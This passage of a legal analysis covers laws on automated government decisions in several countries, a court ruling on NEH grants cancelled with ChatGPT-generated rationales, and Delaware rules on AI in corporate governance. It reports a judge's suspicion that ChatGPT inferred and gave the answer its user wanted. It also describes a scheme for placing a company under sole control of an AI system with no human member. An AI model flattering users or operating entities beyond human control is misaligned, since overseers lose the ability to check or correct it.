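Europe's rules do not settle how much automation is desirable. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) notes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires public authorities to use AI to become more efficient. But the law also keeps a human solely responsible for the decision. Conticelli (2026) warns in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that people may have weaker procedural rights than if a civil servant had handled the whole case.

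Article 22 may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This change would matter less to a benefits agency, which would still need a law to authorise its system. The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.

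### Britain's wider permission

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced most of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows an organisation to make significant decisions by software alone. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The protection therefore comes mostly after the decision and depends on her knowing that she can ask.

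The old restriction still applies in part to sensitive data, including health information. A decision that relies on such data may be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law provides a basis for it and there is also a substantial public interest. Many of the terminations in Case A would depend on medical records, so the agency would still have to meet this stricter test.

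The 2025 Act concerns data protection and does not let a computer exercise a minister's powers. A department would ordinarily need other legislation for that, because the *Carltona* principle lets officials, not computers, use those powers. For most social security benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. Parliament was not thinking of AI agents that choose their own evidence, but the wording does not exclude them. A claimant would have to argue that an officer cannot be responsible for the operation of a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

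### Germany's limit on discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means the law lets an official choose among outcomes, such as whether to waive a fee. A margin of assessment means courts accept an official's judgement within limits, as they do with exam marks.

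The second condition excludes fewer cases than a foreign reader might expect. German courts normally decide for themselves whether an official has correctly applied a vague term such as "unable to work", so the official has no margin of assessment, even though applying the term takes judgement. Read literally, section 35a would let a legislature automate the finding that someone is unable to work. Its drafters were probably thinking of simpler cases, such as a fee read from a table.

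Section 35a also does not apply to most social benefits, which have a separate provision in the German Social Code. An authority may fully automate those decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it must consider any relevant facts the claimant reports that the program would miss. A German version of Case A would probably depend on this provision. A doctor's letter describing an illness that comes and goes looks like a good reason to involve an official, and an authority whose AI agent read the letter and continued without one would be taking a risk.

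### Australia's deemed decisions

Australian statutes authorize automated decisions most directly. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and each output legally counts as the head's own decision. Statutes on migration and other fields have similar provisions. All these provisions remove the difficulty in *Pintarich*, because a decision under them doesn't require anyone's mental process.

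However, treating the output as her decision does not make it lawful. Robodebt was unlawful because it applied a rule that conflicted with the statute, and a later system failed because it left no room for discretion. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to let officials choose whether to cancel certain jobseekers' payments, which they had previously been required to cancel. The department did not update its software. By July 2024 the system had cancelled the payments of 964 people without anyone considering their circumstances, and in August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. A more capable AI agent might have considered each person's circumstances, but a court would then have to decide whether that counts as exercising the discretion.

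The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The government accepted the recommendation and held a public consultation that ended in January 2025. A narrower reform takes effect on December 10, 2026, when government agencies and larger companies must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make. A claimant could learn from such a policy that her agency uses software, but not what result it produced in her case.

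### US guidance on high-impact AI

Congress has passed no comparable law. The nearest federal equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to agencies in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government programmes. An AI agent that only recommends ending benefits can therefore also be high-impact, and the agency in Case A could not avoid the label just by having a person sign off on the recommendation.

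Agencies had a year to comply. They must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where possible, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can waive them in particular cases.

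The Biden administration's memorandum, which this one replaced, also required agencies to give people reasonable and timely notice about the AI. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman find no such duty to the affected person in the new version. This weakens the right to human review, because a claimant who assumes that a person made the decision may not ask for a review. Due process still entitles her to notice that her payments will end and why, but probably not to notice that software was involved, unless she needs to know that to answer the case against her.

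The memorandum binds federal agencies, but a claimant cannot sue to enforce it. If the Secretary ignored it, OMB or the President could order her to comply, and Congress could question her. In a lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act, a claimant might still use the memorandum as evidence that the agency skipped precautions the government considered necessary, and a judge could find that persuasive without treating the memorandum as law. The memorandum would help a claimant even less against a state agency like Michigan's, because OMB's instructions are addressed to the federal government.

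## A case worked through: the grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, writers and research institutions, worth over $100 million. Two DOGE officials had used ChatGPT to produce reasons for the cancellations. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled for them in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

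### Who held the power

Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to the agency's chair, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The chair acts with the advice of a council of 26 private citizens who know the humanities well. With narrow exceptions, the chair may not approve or refuse an application before receiving the council's recommendation.

The statute gives the chair much less power over grants already made. If a recipient substantially fails to serve a grant's purposes, the chair may count that against future applications, forbid the recipient to use NEH's name, or require a disclaimer in the published work. The statute does not list cancellation among these penalties. A federal regulation lets agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, who had worked at NEH for about two decades, could recall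 only "a couple" of cancelled grants, all involving recipients who had broken the terms.

DOGE has no role in this scheme. The President created it by executive order in January 2025, and his orders directed its teams to advise agency heads.

### From a spreadsheet to 1,400 letters

Other executive orders directed agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to these subjects.

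On March 12, 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met NEH's leaders. Neither man had administered grants or worked in government before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

He then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He entered the short description of each grant into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

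The words "at all" in the question made a yes more likely. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, saying that they offer insight into Jewish thought. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answer Fox wanted and given it. She cited no test of this, and the question's wording alone may explain many of the answers.

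Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose grants. The final lists marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI and gave a "DEI Rationale". About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Because so few were kept, ChatGPT may not have changed many outcomes, and it was probably more useful as a quick source of reasons to cancel grants.

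### The acting chair objects

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On March 31, Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

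The next day, McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its own "DEI Rationale" showed no connection to DEI. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

Lawyers later asked McDonald about individual grants. One would have paid for teaching about the Holocaust at a Catholic centre at Seton Hall University. McDonald testified that the grant had nothing to do with DEI and was not wasteful, but Fox had put it on the list of grants to cancel. Another would have digitised African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and ChatGPT's reason was that the project "contributes to inclusivity". McDonald disagreed with that too. Congress had told NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority communities.

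Fox drafted the termination letters and sent them from an address outside NEH. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom. One version of the letter did not mention DEI. It told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The head of NEH's research division wrote that "this was not an agency decision".

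### How the evidence came out

The government first filed 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT or explained how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations, mainly on free speech grounds, but she thought the claim that DOGE had acted without authority was unlikely to succeed.

In December she ordered the government to search DOGE's files as well. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. The claim about DOGE's authority succeeded on this evidence. Some messages may be lost. McDonald testified that he had set his messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to delete themselves after a few days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

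Few people who challenge an agency's decision get evidence like this, because the 1941 *Morgan* ruling usually protects officials from questions about their thinking. Without the emails and testimony, the court would have had letters with the acting chair's name on them and little reason to doubt that he had made the decision.

### Free speech

The government may spend money to promote its own message and leave out views it dislikes. It has much less freedom to do so when it pays private people to express their own views. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not fund lawyers for the poor while forbidding those lawyers to challenge welfare laws.

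McMahon found that NEH grants pay for private speech. Congress wanted them to encourage "freedom of thought, imagination, and inquiry", recipients can copyright their work, and publications carry a notice that their views are not necessarily NEH's. The government therefore could not cancel a grant over the viewpoint it saw in the project. She called Fox's question to ChatGPT "a purely ideological filter".

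One could object that the question selected grants by subject rather than by viewpoint, since a history of plastics does not argue for diversity. She answered that officials violate the First Amendment if they cancel a grant because they believe it expresses a view they dislike, even if they have misread it. This is convincing for the many projects about persecuted minorities, but it is less clear that anyone at DOGE thought the plastics historian held any view about DEI.

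### Equal protection

The Fifth Amendment limits the federal government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. The judge wrote that officials may not pursue their priorities by "making race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, or sex the determinative factor" in cancelling grants (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*).

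Fox's keyword searches were strong evidence of this because they were one-sided. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* points out that he searched for "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color) and "gay", but not for "white" or "heterosexual". ChatGPT's reasons were often just as explicit. It flagged a study of graphic narratives by Jewish women who survived the Holocaust because the works revealed "diverse, gendered ways" of experiencing it.

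### DOGE's lack of authority

Third, the court held that the cancellations were ultra vires because DOGE's staff had no legal power to make them. Such claims rarely succeed. The plaintiffs had to show that no statute barred the court from reviewing the cancellations, that they had no other adequate way to challenge them, and that the officials had plainly exceeded their powers.

The government had made the last point easier to prove by telling the Supreme Court, in another case, that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory" and that no statute had created it. If so, DOGE had no power to cancel grants, and the remaining dispute was whether it had done so. The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider".

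McMahon found that DOGE controlled the lists, overruled McDonald when he objected, added further grants and sent the letters. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. She concluded that his testimony could not outweigh his email, and that his signature was "simply a fig leaf".

The executive orders could not give DOGE authority over the grants either. The judge relied on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War. Congress had given NEH's chair the power to make decisions about grants, so the President could not transfer that power to DOGE by executive order.

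She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else.

### Blaming the chatbot

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the officials, had done any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. The judge refused to treat the software as an independent actor that separated the officials from the result.

McMahon's findings show why the argument was weak. Fox wrote the question, chose what information ChatGPT would receive and decided to use its answers. No grant ended until he put it on a list and sent a letter. She wrote that "the Government, using ChatGPT" had classified the projects about the Holocaust as DEI.

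This treats ChatGPT as an instrument, as Coglianese and Lehr do when they defend agencies' use of machine learning. But an official who uses a tool is responsible for what it produces. An agency can hardly rely on that view to keep its authority and then abandon it when the output is discriminatory.

The answer would have been less obvious if the officials had given an AI agent a neutral instruction, such as "cancel the least valuable grants", and the agent had cancelled mostly projects about minorities. The agency would still have been responsible for the cancellations, but equal protection generally forbids only deliberate discrimination, and the plaintiffs might have struggled to show that any official intended it. Fox had asked about DEI directly, so this difficulty did not arise.

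### What the court left undecided

The court did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court suggested that such challenges to cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly decides claims for money against the government. The Authors Guild and the individual recipients conceded that these orders appeared to block their claims under the Act. The judge had already found enough reason to restore the grants, so she left the issue for later.

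The case therefore does not establish whether an agency can meet its duty of reasoned decisionmaking with one-sentence reasons from a chatbot. The reasons given here would probably have failed, since even McDonald agreed that some made no sense, and nobody had checked them against the applications.

The decision also does not mean that an AI system may never decide. Fox and Cavanaugh lacked authority because Congress had not given them the power to cancel grants, and they would have lacked it even if they had read every application closely and never opened ChatGPT. The court did not consider an AI agent acting alone, since ChatGPT made recommendations and humans acted on them.

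### If the chair had adopted the list unread

Even if McDonald had raised no objection, signed the list without opening it and had his own staff send the letters, the free speech and equal protection claims would probably still have succeeded, because the government would have chosen the grants by the same criteria.

It would be much harder to show that the cancellations were ultra vires, because the officer whom Congress named would have approved them, and courts often give formal approval considerable weight. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court was not troubled by how freely the FCC approved a private company's figures. The comparison is loose, since Fox and Cavanaugh were government employees, but the government would surely make it. A chair who signs without reading still has the power to refuse, even though he hasn't used it. But McDonald tried to save some of the grants, and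 DOGE overruled him.

Two passages in the opinion would help the grant recipients. In the first, McMahon wrote that a decision-maker who cannot explain the choices does not exercise "meaningful decisionmaking authority". That would also describe a chair who had never opened the list, although McMahon used the point as evidence of who had decided, not as a separate requirement for every official. In the second, she read the statute as giving nobody the power to cancel grants in bulk for ideological reasons, which would make the cancellations unlawful even if the chair had studied every file.

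The second passage is more useful, but the Supreme Court has warned against presenting ordinary disputes about a statute's meaning as ultra vires claims. The recipients would normally bring such a dispute under the Administrative Procedure Act, where the emergency orders might block them.

In Case A, a claimant could rely on this decision if a White House team ran the AI agent and ended her payments over the Secretary's objection. The decision would help her much less if the Secretary approved all 10,000 terminations each month with a single signature. She would do better to argue that she did not receive a proper hearing or adequate reasons.

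### The appeal

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August, the trial judge ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers are later entitled to fees from it. The lawyers had asked for 15%, but she noted that every dollar withheld would be unavailable for the work NEH had approved. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, lists the appeal as still pending.

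The scholarly associations have their own appeal over NEH offices and programmes that the government closed, and the court scheduled argument for May 29, 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

The Second Circuit may decide the government's appeal on the question of which court should have heard the case. The government argued that the dispute over cancelled grants is a contract dispute that belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon disagreed, because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power rather than on the terms of their grants. If the Second Circuit sides with the government, it could overturn her judgment without deciding who had the power to cancel the grants. If it affirms her ruling on DOGE's authority, federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont will have to follow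 its decision. For now, other judges may find her opinion persuasive but are not bound by it.

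## What a company board may pass on

Company law also gives power to particular people, the directors, but on the understanding that others will do much of the work. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", so the board may direct other people's work. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and none of their boards could approve every purchase order. Airlines, for example, have used software to set many fares for decades, and they have to honour the tickets passengers buy.

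Company law therefore already allows machines to make some binding decisions. It is unclear whether they may also make decisions that directors usually make themselves, such as buying another company.

### Which roles can an AI system fill?

Under section 141(b), every director must be a natural person, which excludes AI systems and other companies. A motion normally needs the votes of a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. Suppose a company announces a five-member board of four humans and an AI system. Two humans vote for a takeover, two vote against, and the AI system votes in favour. Legally the motion has failed, because only two of the four real directors supported it. If three humans had voted in favour, it would have passed however the AI system voted.

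A Delaware director cannot validly promise always to vote as an AI system advises, because directors may not vote by proxy and each owes the company her own judgment.

Section 141(c) lets the board delegate most of its powers to a committee, even a committee of one, but only directors can serve on the committee. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve a transaction that the statute requires the company to put to its stockholders. The full board must therefore approve the largest mergers.

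The rules for officers, such as the chief executive, are looser. Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board set their titles and duties, and it does not repeat the words "natural person". But its wording implies that a "person" holds each office and can resign from it, so an AI system probably cannot be chief financial officer. This may matter little in practice, since a board can let software do part of an officer's work without giving it the title.

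When directors make a decision themselves, section 141(e) protects them if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also covers reliance on "any other person", if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expertise and if the company chose the person with reasonable care. An AI system is not a person, so a board that relies directly on its output may fall outside this protection. The board's position is better if the chief financial officer has tested the system, presents its valuation as part of her own report and can answer questions about it, because the directors are then relying on her. If she merely forwards a number she cannot explain, they are relying on little more than the system's output.

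Section 141(f), a less familiar rule, might give an AI agent a larger role. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, and a consent can take effect on a future event up to 60 days later unless the director revokes it first. The directors could agree today to buy a named company for $40 million if the AI agent finds within 60 days that the seller's accounts match its tax returns. In that case, humans would have chosen the target and the price. A consent to buy "whichever company the agent selects" would be much harder to defend, although no court appears to have ruled on either version.

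### When delegation becomes abdication

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) shows how much authority a board can delegate. DSC Communications, a telecoms equipment maker, had made James Donald "responsible for the general management of the affairs of the company". If the board kept interfering in a way he believed in good faith was unreasonable, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect his pay for up to six and a half years. At 1992 rates, that was about $6 million in salary and bonuses, plus other benefits. A stockholder argued that the directors had abdicated their authority because they could no longer afford to overrule Donald.

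The court disagreed. The board could still direct the company, though it might have to pay to do so. An informed decision to delegate is also itself a business judgment. On this reasoning, a costly contract with an AI vendor is not abdication merely because the board would hesitate to cancel it. The ruling also let stockholders bring an abdication claim in their own name, without first asking the board to sue on the company's behalf.

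Ken Moelis, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had much more control over his board. In 2014, the day before the company's shares began trading, he and the company signed an agreement that required his written consent for eighteen kinds of action, including adopting a budget, replacing senior officers, merging and renaming the company. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Laster (2024) wrote that with these terms in place "the Board is not really a board", and held that they violated section 141(a).

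Laster applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), which asks whether an arrangement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. The company objected that every contract limits a board. A promise to buy from one supplier, for example, stops the company from buying elsewhere. Laster answered that a judge can readily tell a supply contract from an agreement about who runs the company.

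An ordinary contract for an AI system that values takeover targets resembles the supply contract. But if the board could not cancel the contract and could not buy anything without the system's approval, the system would be in much the same position as Ken Moelis. Even if the contract called this power a veto, a power to block nearly everything is in effect a power to decide. The judge saw nothing wrong, however, with directors who freely choose to follow the chief executive's advice. By the same logic, a board that remains free to refuse may adopt an AI system's recommendation every month for years without violating section 141(a), although whether the directors were careful is a separate issue.

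### The 2024 amendment and the appeal

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), in effect since August 1, 2024. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that this section lets a company make contracts of this kind with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). An AI vendor is not usually a stockholder. It could buy one share, but the amendment covers contracts with stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, and a court might not accept that a software supplier had signed as one.

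The amendment did not apply to pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the founder's rights violated section 141(a). According to Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the court held that the terms were at most voidable, meaning valid until a court sets them aside, whereas a void act never has any effect. That distinction decided the case because waiting too long can bar a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one. The stockholder had sued almost nine years after the agreement, far beyond the three-year limit that the court used as its guide.

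An arrangement is now void only if the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. Moelis could have put the founder's rights in its charter, the founding document filed with the state, so the agreement was not void. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, calls this "hypothetical legal significance" and doubts that the older cases under section 141(a) are still good law on voidness. The *Abercrombie* test may still apply to whether a board has given away too much, but failing it no longer automatically makes an arrangement void.

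The charter is also the most promising way for a company to bind its board to an AI system. Section 141(a) lets a charter transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons". An AI system does not qualify, but a company that operates one might. Laster infers from the appeal that the board has no core of power that a charter cannot change. The inference rests partly on the Supreme Court's silence, because the court did not adopt the argument that such a core exists. The rights at issue also left the directors with a part in each decision. A charter that removed them from acquisitions would go further, and section 141(b) would still require the company to have human directors.

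A company can instead include an exception to an approval right. The founders of Goosehead Insurance also had a right to approve major decisions. In a settlement that Laster approved in June 2026, they accepted that the board could act without their consent where its duties to the company required it. A contract that makes an AI system's approval a condition of every acquisition could include the same exception.

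### What directors must supervise

A board that lawfully delegates a task must still supervise it. Directors' duties to the company come more from judges' decisions than from the statute, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains. The duty of oversight is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients.

According to Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight*, directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reasonable system for reporting problems to them, or by consciously ignoring what such a system reveals. Both require bad faith. A stupid mistake is not enough, nor is a system that works badly, as long as the directors made a genuine effort.

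*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a rare case that survived a motion to dismiss. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The company made little besides ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the directors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), by contrast, a bank had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, but the directors still won. The bank had a reasonable reporting system, and the stockholders could not show that the board had ignored any warning it produced.

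Oversight claims mostly concern broken laws rather than bad investments. After Citigroup lost billions on risky mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused in 2009 to hold its directors liable for misjudging the market. An AI agent that overpays for companies would therefore seldom support a *Caremark* claim. The risk is greater if the agent buys a firm that pays bribes, or if it skips the checks that keep the company from dealing with people under sanctions.

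The same duty applies when AI does the monitoring. Matera argues that the legal standard stays the same and only the proof changes. If a program never gave directors a warning, they did not consciously ignore one, but they may have consciously ignored signs that the program had stopped working. Suppose a bank's system usually flags 400 suspicious payments a month. After an update it flags 30, while regulators are asking more questions. A director who sees both facts and does nothing is in a worse position than one who never had a reason to doubt the system.

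CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that boards put a named manager in charge of an AI system, review its performance regularly and ensure that serious problems reach the directors. It also says that a board which adopts a system and never asks about it again may get little protection from section 141(e). The advice is sensible, but it describes good practice more than the minimum for avoiding liability, since a careless board with a mediocre reporting system will usually still win if it is sued.

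*Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) starts from the broader idea that directors are responsible for ensuring that the people to whom they delegate power use it for the company's purposes. This idea fits an AI agent with a budget better than the bad-faith test does. A human manager who receives delegated power owes duties to the company, and since the *McDonald's* decision of 2023 these include overseeing her own area. An AI agent owes no duties, so the board needs a human manager who owes them.

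### Should courts defer to a board that followed an algorithm?

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly and will normally uphold their decision if they were informed, honest and free of conflicts of interest. Scholars disagree about whether a board should receive the same deference when an AI system effectively made the decision.

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks whether directors still "own" a decision when they rely on an AI system to make it. She rejects comparing the system to a tool like a spreadsheet, which would mean the board owns the decision even if it follows the output almost blindly. She also rejects comparing it to an expert adviser. In her example, a board asks an AI system what price investors will pay when the company first sells shares to the public. The prediction might depend on the company's credit rating, but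 also on the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. Directors could ask a human banker why any of these should matter, but an AI system finds correlations, and even a list of the factors it used may not reveal a mistake.

Her argument is strongest for the predictive models she mainly describes. The AI agents of 2026 can show the documents they relied on, recalculate with different assumptions and answer follow-up questions. An agent's answers may not reveal how it reached the first result, but directors can check them against the accounts, which is much of what they do with a banker's answers.

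German law offers a workable standard for that check. In the case Langenbucher describes, a company's executives relied on a law firm for a plan to raise capital, and the plan turned out to be illegal. The court held that the executives had to use their own knowledge and experience to examine whether the advice was plausible. A board could do the same with an AI system's valuation without understanding the model. If the system values a chain of 30 bakeries at $900 million, for example, a director should ask whether the bakeries could sell enough bread to justify that figure.

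Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, would keep the business judgment rule's deference to directors only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". Otherwise, they argue, the rule protects directors who abdicate their responsibility. The EU's AI Act does not regulate boards directly, but they expect it to raise expectations of boards because it requires human oversight and records for high-risk systems. They also worry that directors will produce the records without exercising judgment.

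The difficulty with their position is that courts already defer to hunches. A board may buy a company partly because the chair has a good feeling about its founder. It seems odd to protect that decision but not one based on a model that has predicted the results of 200 similar purchases fairly well. Langenbucher also cites research in which people working with AI made worse decisions than the AI alone, so adding human judgment will not always help stockholders.

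The rule exists because stockholders elected the directors to take risks and can remove them, and because judges are poorly placed to do the job instead, not because directors are usually right. A board that studies a model's record and then decides to use it has made a judgment about the model. That ought to be enough for small, similar purchases. But the model may have no comparable record for a purchase that would double the company's size, and the directors would need to form a view of the deal itself.

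*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) suggests that Delaware judges would agree. Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had not read the agreement or asked how he had arrived at the price, and the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Relying instead on an AI system's one-line recommendation would not clearly have improved their position.

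### British directors

British law is less strict than Delaware's about who sits on a board. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company needs only one director who is a natural person, and the others may be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to restrict corporate directors, but a decade later the restriction had not taken effect. An AI system cannot itself be a director, but a company that follows an AI system's instructions could serve alongside a human director, which Delaware's rule prevents.

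Section 173 of the Act is stricter, requiring every director to exercise independent judgment. Directors may take advice, including from software, but must make up their own minds. A director does not breach this duty by following an agreement in which the company has properly limited its directors' future choices, or by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. A company might therefore write into its constitution that the board will follow an AI system on certain purchases. The directors would still owe a separate duty of reasonable care.

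British directors also remain responsible for supervising what they delegate. After the trader Nick Leeson destroyed Barings Bank in 1995 with losses of more than £800 million, a court banned several of its directors from running companies for failing to supervise him. Incompetence can be enough for a ban, whereas a stockholder suing under *Caremark* must prove bad faith. A British director who never asks what the AI agent has been buying may therefore risk a ban in circumstances where a Delaware director would risk little.

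### AI systems with seats on boards

A few companies have announced AI board members. The earliest well-known example is VITAL, a program that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, presented as a member of its board in 2014. The firm said it would not invest in a company without the program's support. The firm's managing partner later said that Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director and that it had observer status. The human directors had agreed among themselves not to act without it.

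In 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend board meetings, analyse data and offer advice. IHC described the system as an observer without a vote, so it raises no question about who may be a director.

In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced an AI system called SKAI, which news reports described as a voting member of its board. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only individuals to be directors. The fund also operates under a special statute, which could allow an exception, but there is no known legal basis for counting SKAI's vote, and an announcement by the fund could not create one.

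None of the three systems is known to have a legally effective vote. SKAI's vote would matter legally only if it changed a result. If enough humans vote the same way, the resolution is valid without it, and nobody has a reason to go to court. The systems may still influence decisions, particularly where the humans have promised not to act without them, as at Deep Knowledge Ventures. In Delaware, a binding promise like this would raise the same issue as the founder's rights at Moelis.

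### A company with no members

An AI system might avoid the boardroom altogether. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets people put an AI system in control of a company. He uses the limited liability company (LLC), which has members instead of stockholders and needs no board. Under Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members manage the business unless their agreement provides otherwise. His plan works like this:

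1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular AI system's output directs.
3. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.
4. The LLC continues to own property and make contracts, and nobody has the power to change the agreement.

The AI system controls an entity that is already a legal person, without becoming one itself. The plan also avoids making the AI system a manager, a role that the Delaware statute reserves for a "person".

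The third step is the weakest. LLC statutes generally dissolve a company with no members, often after 90 days. Bayern reads some of them as default rules that the operating agreement can replace. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer and critic of the plan, replied in 2018 that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. In Delaware, a memberless LLC can survive if a new member joins within 90 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets. A founder could set the period at 500 years, but a judge might well treat that as an attempt to evade the rule. In another version of the plan, two LLCs own each other, so each technically has a member.

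Even if the plan works in theory, Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC that abuses its legal powers. The company would also need a bank account, and banks normally ask for the name of a human who controls the company.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks Bayern is right about the law and finds the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that such companies would do best in crime, because they cannot go to prison and have no family or reputation to lose. He doubted that any one state could stop them, since a company can move to wherever the rules are loosest. The outcome he fears would require courts to accept Bayern's third step, or something like it, and no court is known to have upheld a memberless company under an AI system's control. A simpler arrangement with less legal risk is for the founder to remain a member but stop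 paying attention, so that the LLC has a lawful owner and the AI system still makes all the decisions.

### The acquisitions in Case B

In Case B, the board of a Delaware corporation wants an AI agent to approve acquisitions. If the $5 million limit covers only the supply contracts, the agent could buy a company of any size. How much the law allows depends largely on the form and size of the purchase.

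| Acquisition | Who must approve it for the buyer | Can the AI agent decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself merges with the target | The board by resolution, and often the stockholders | No |
| The company makes a very large purchase of shares or assets | No specific rule, but section 141(a) still applies | Probably not |
| The company makes a small purchase that fits the board's written criteria | Whoever the board has authorised | Arguably |

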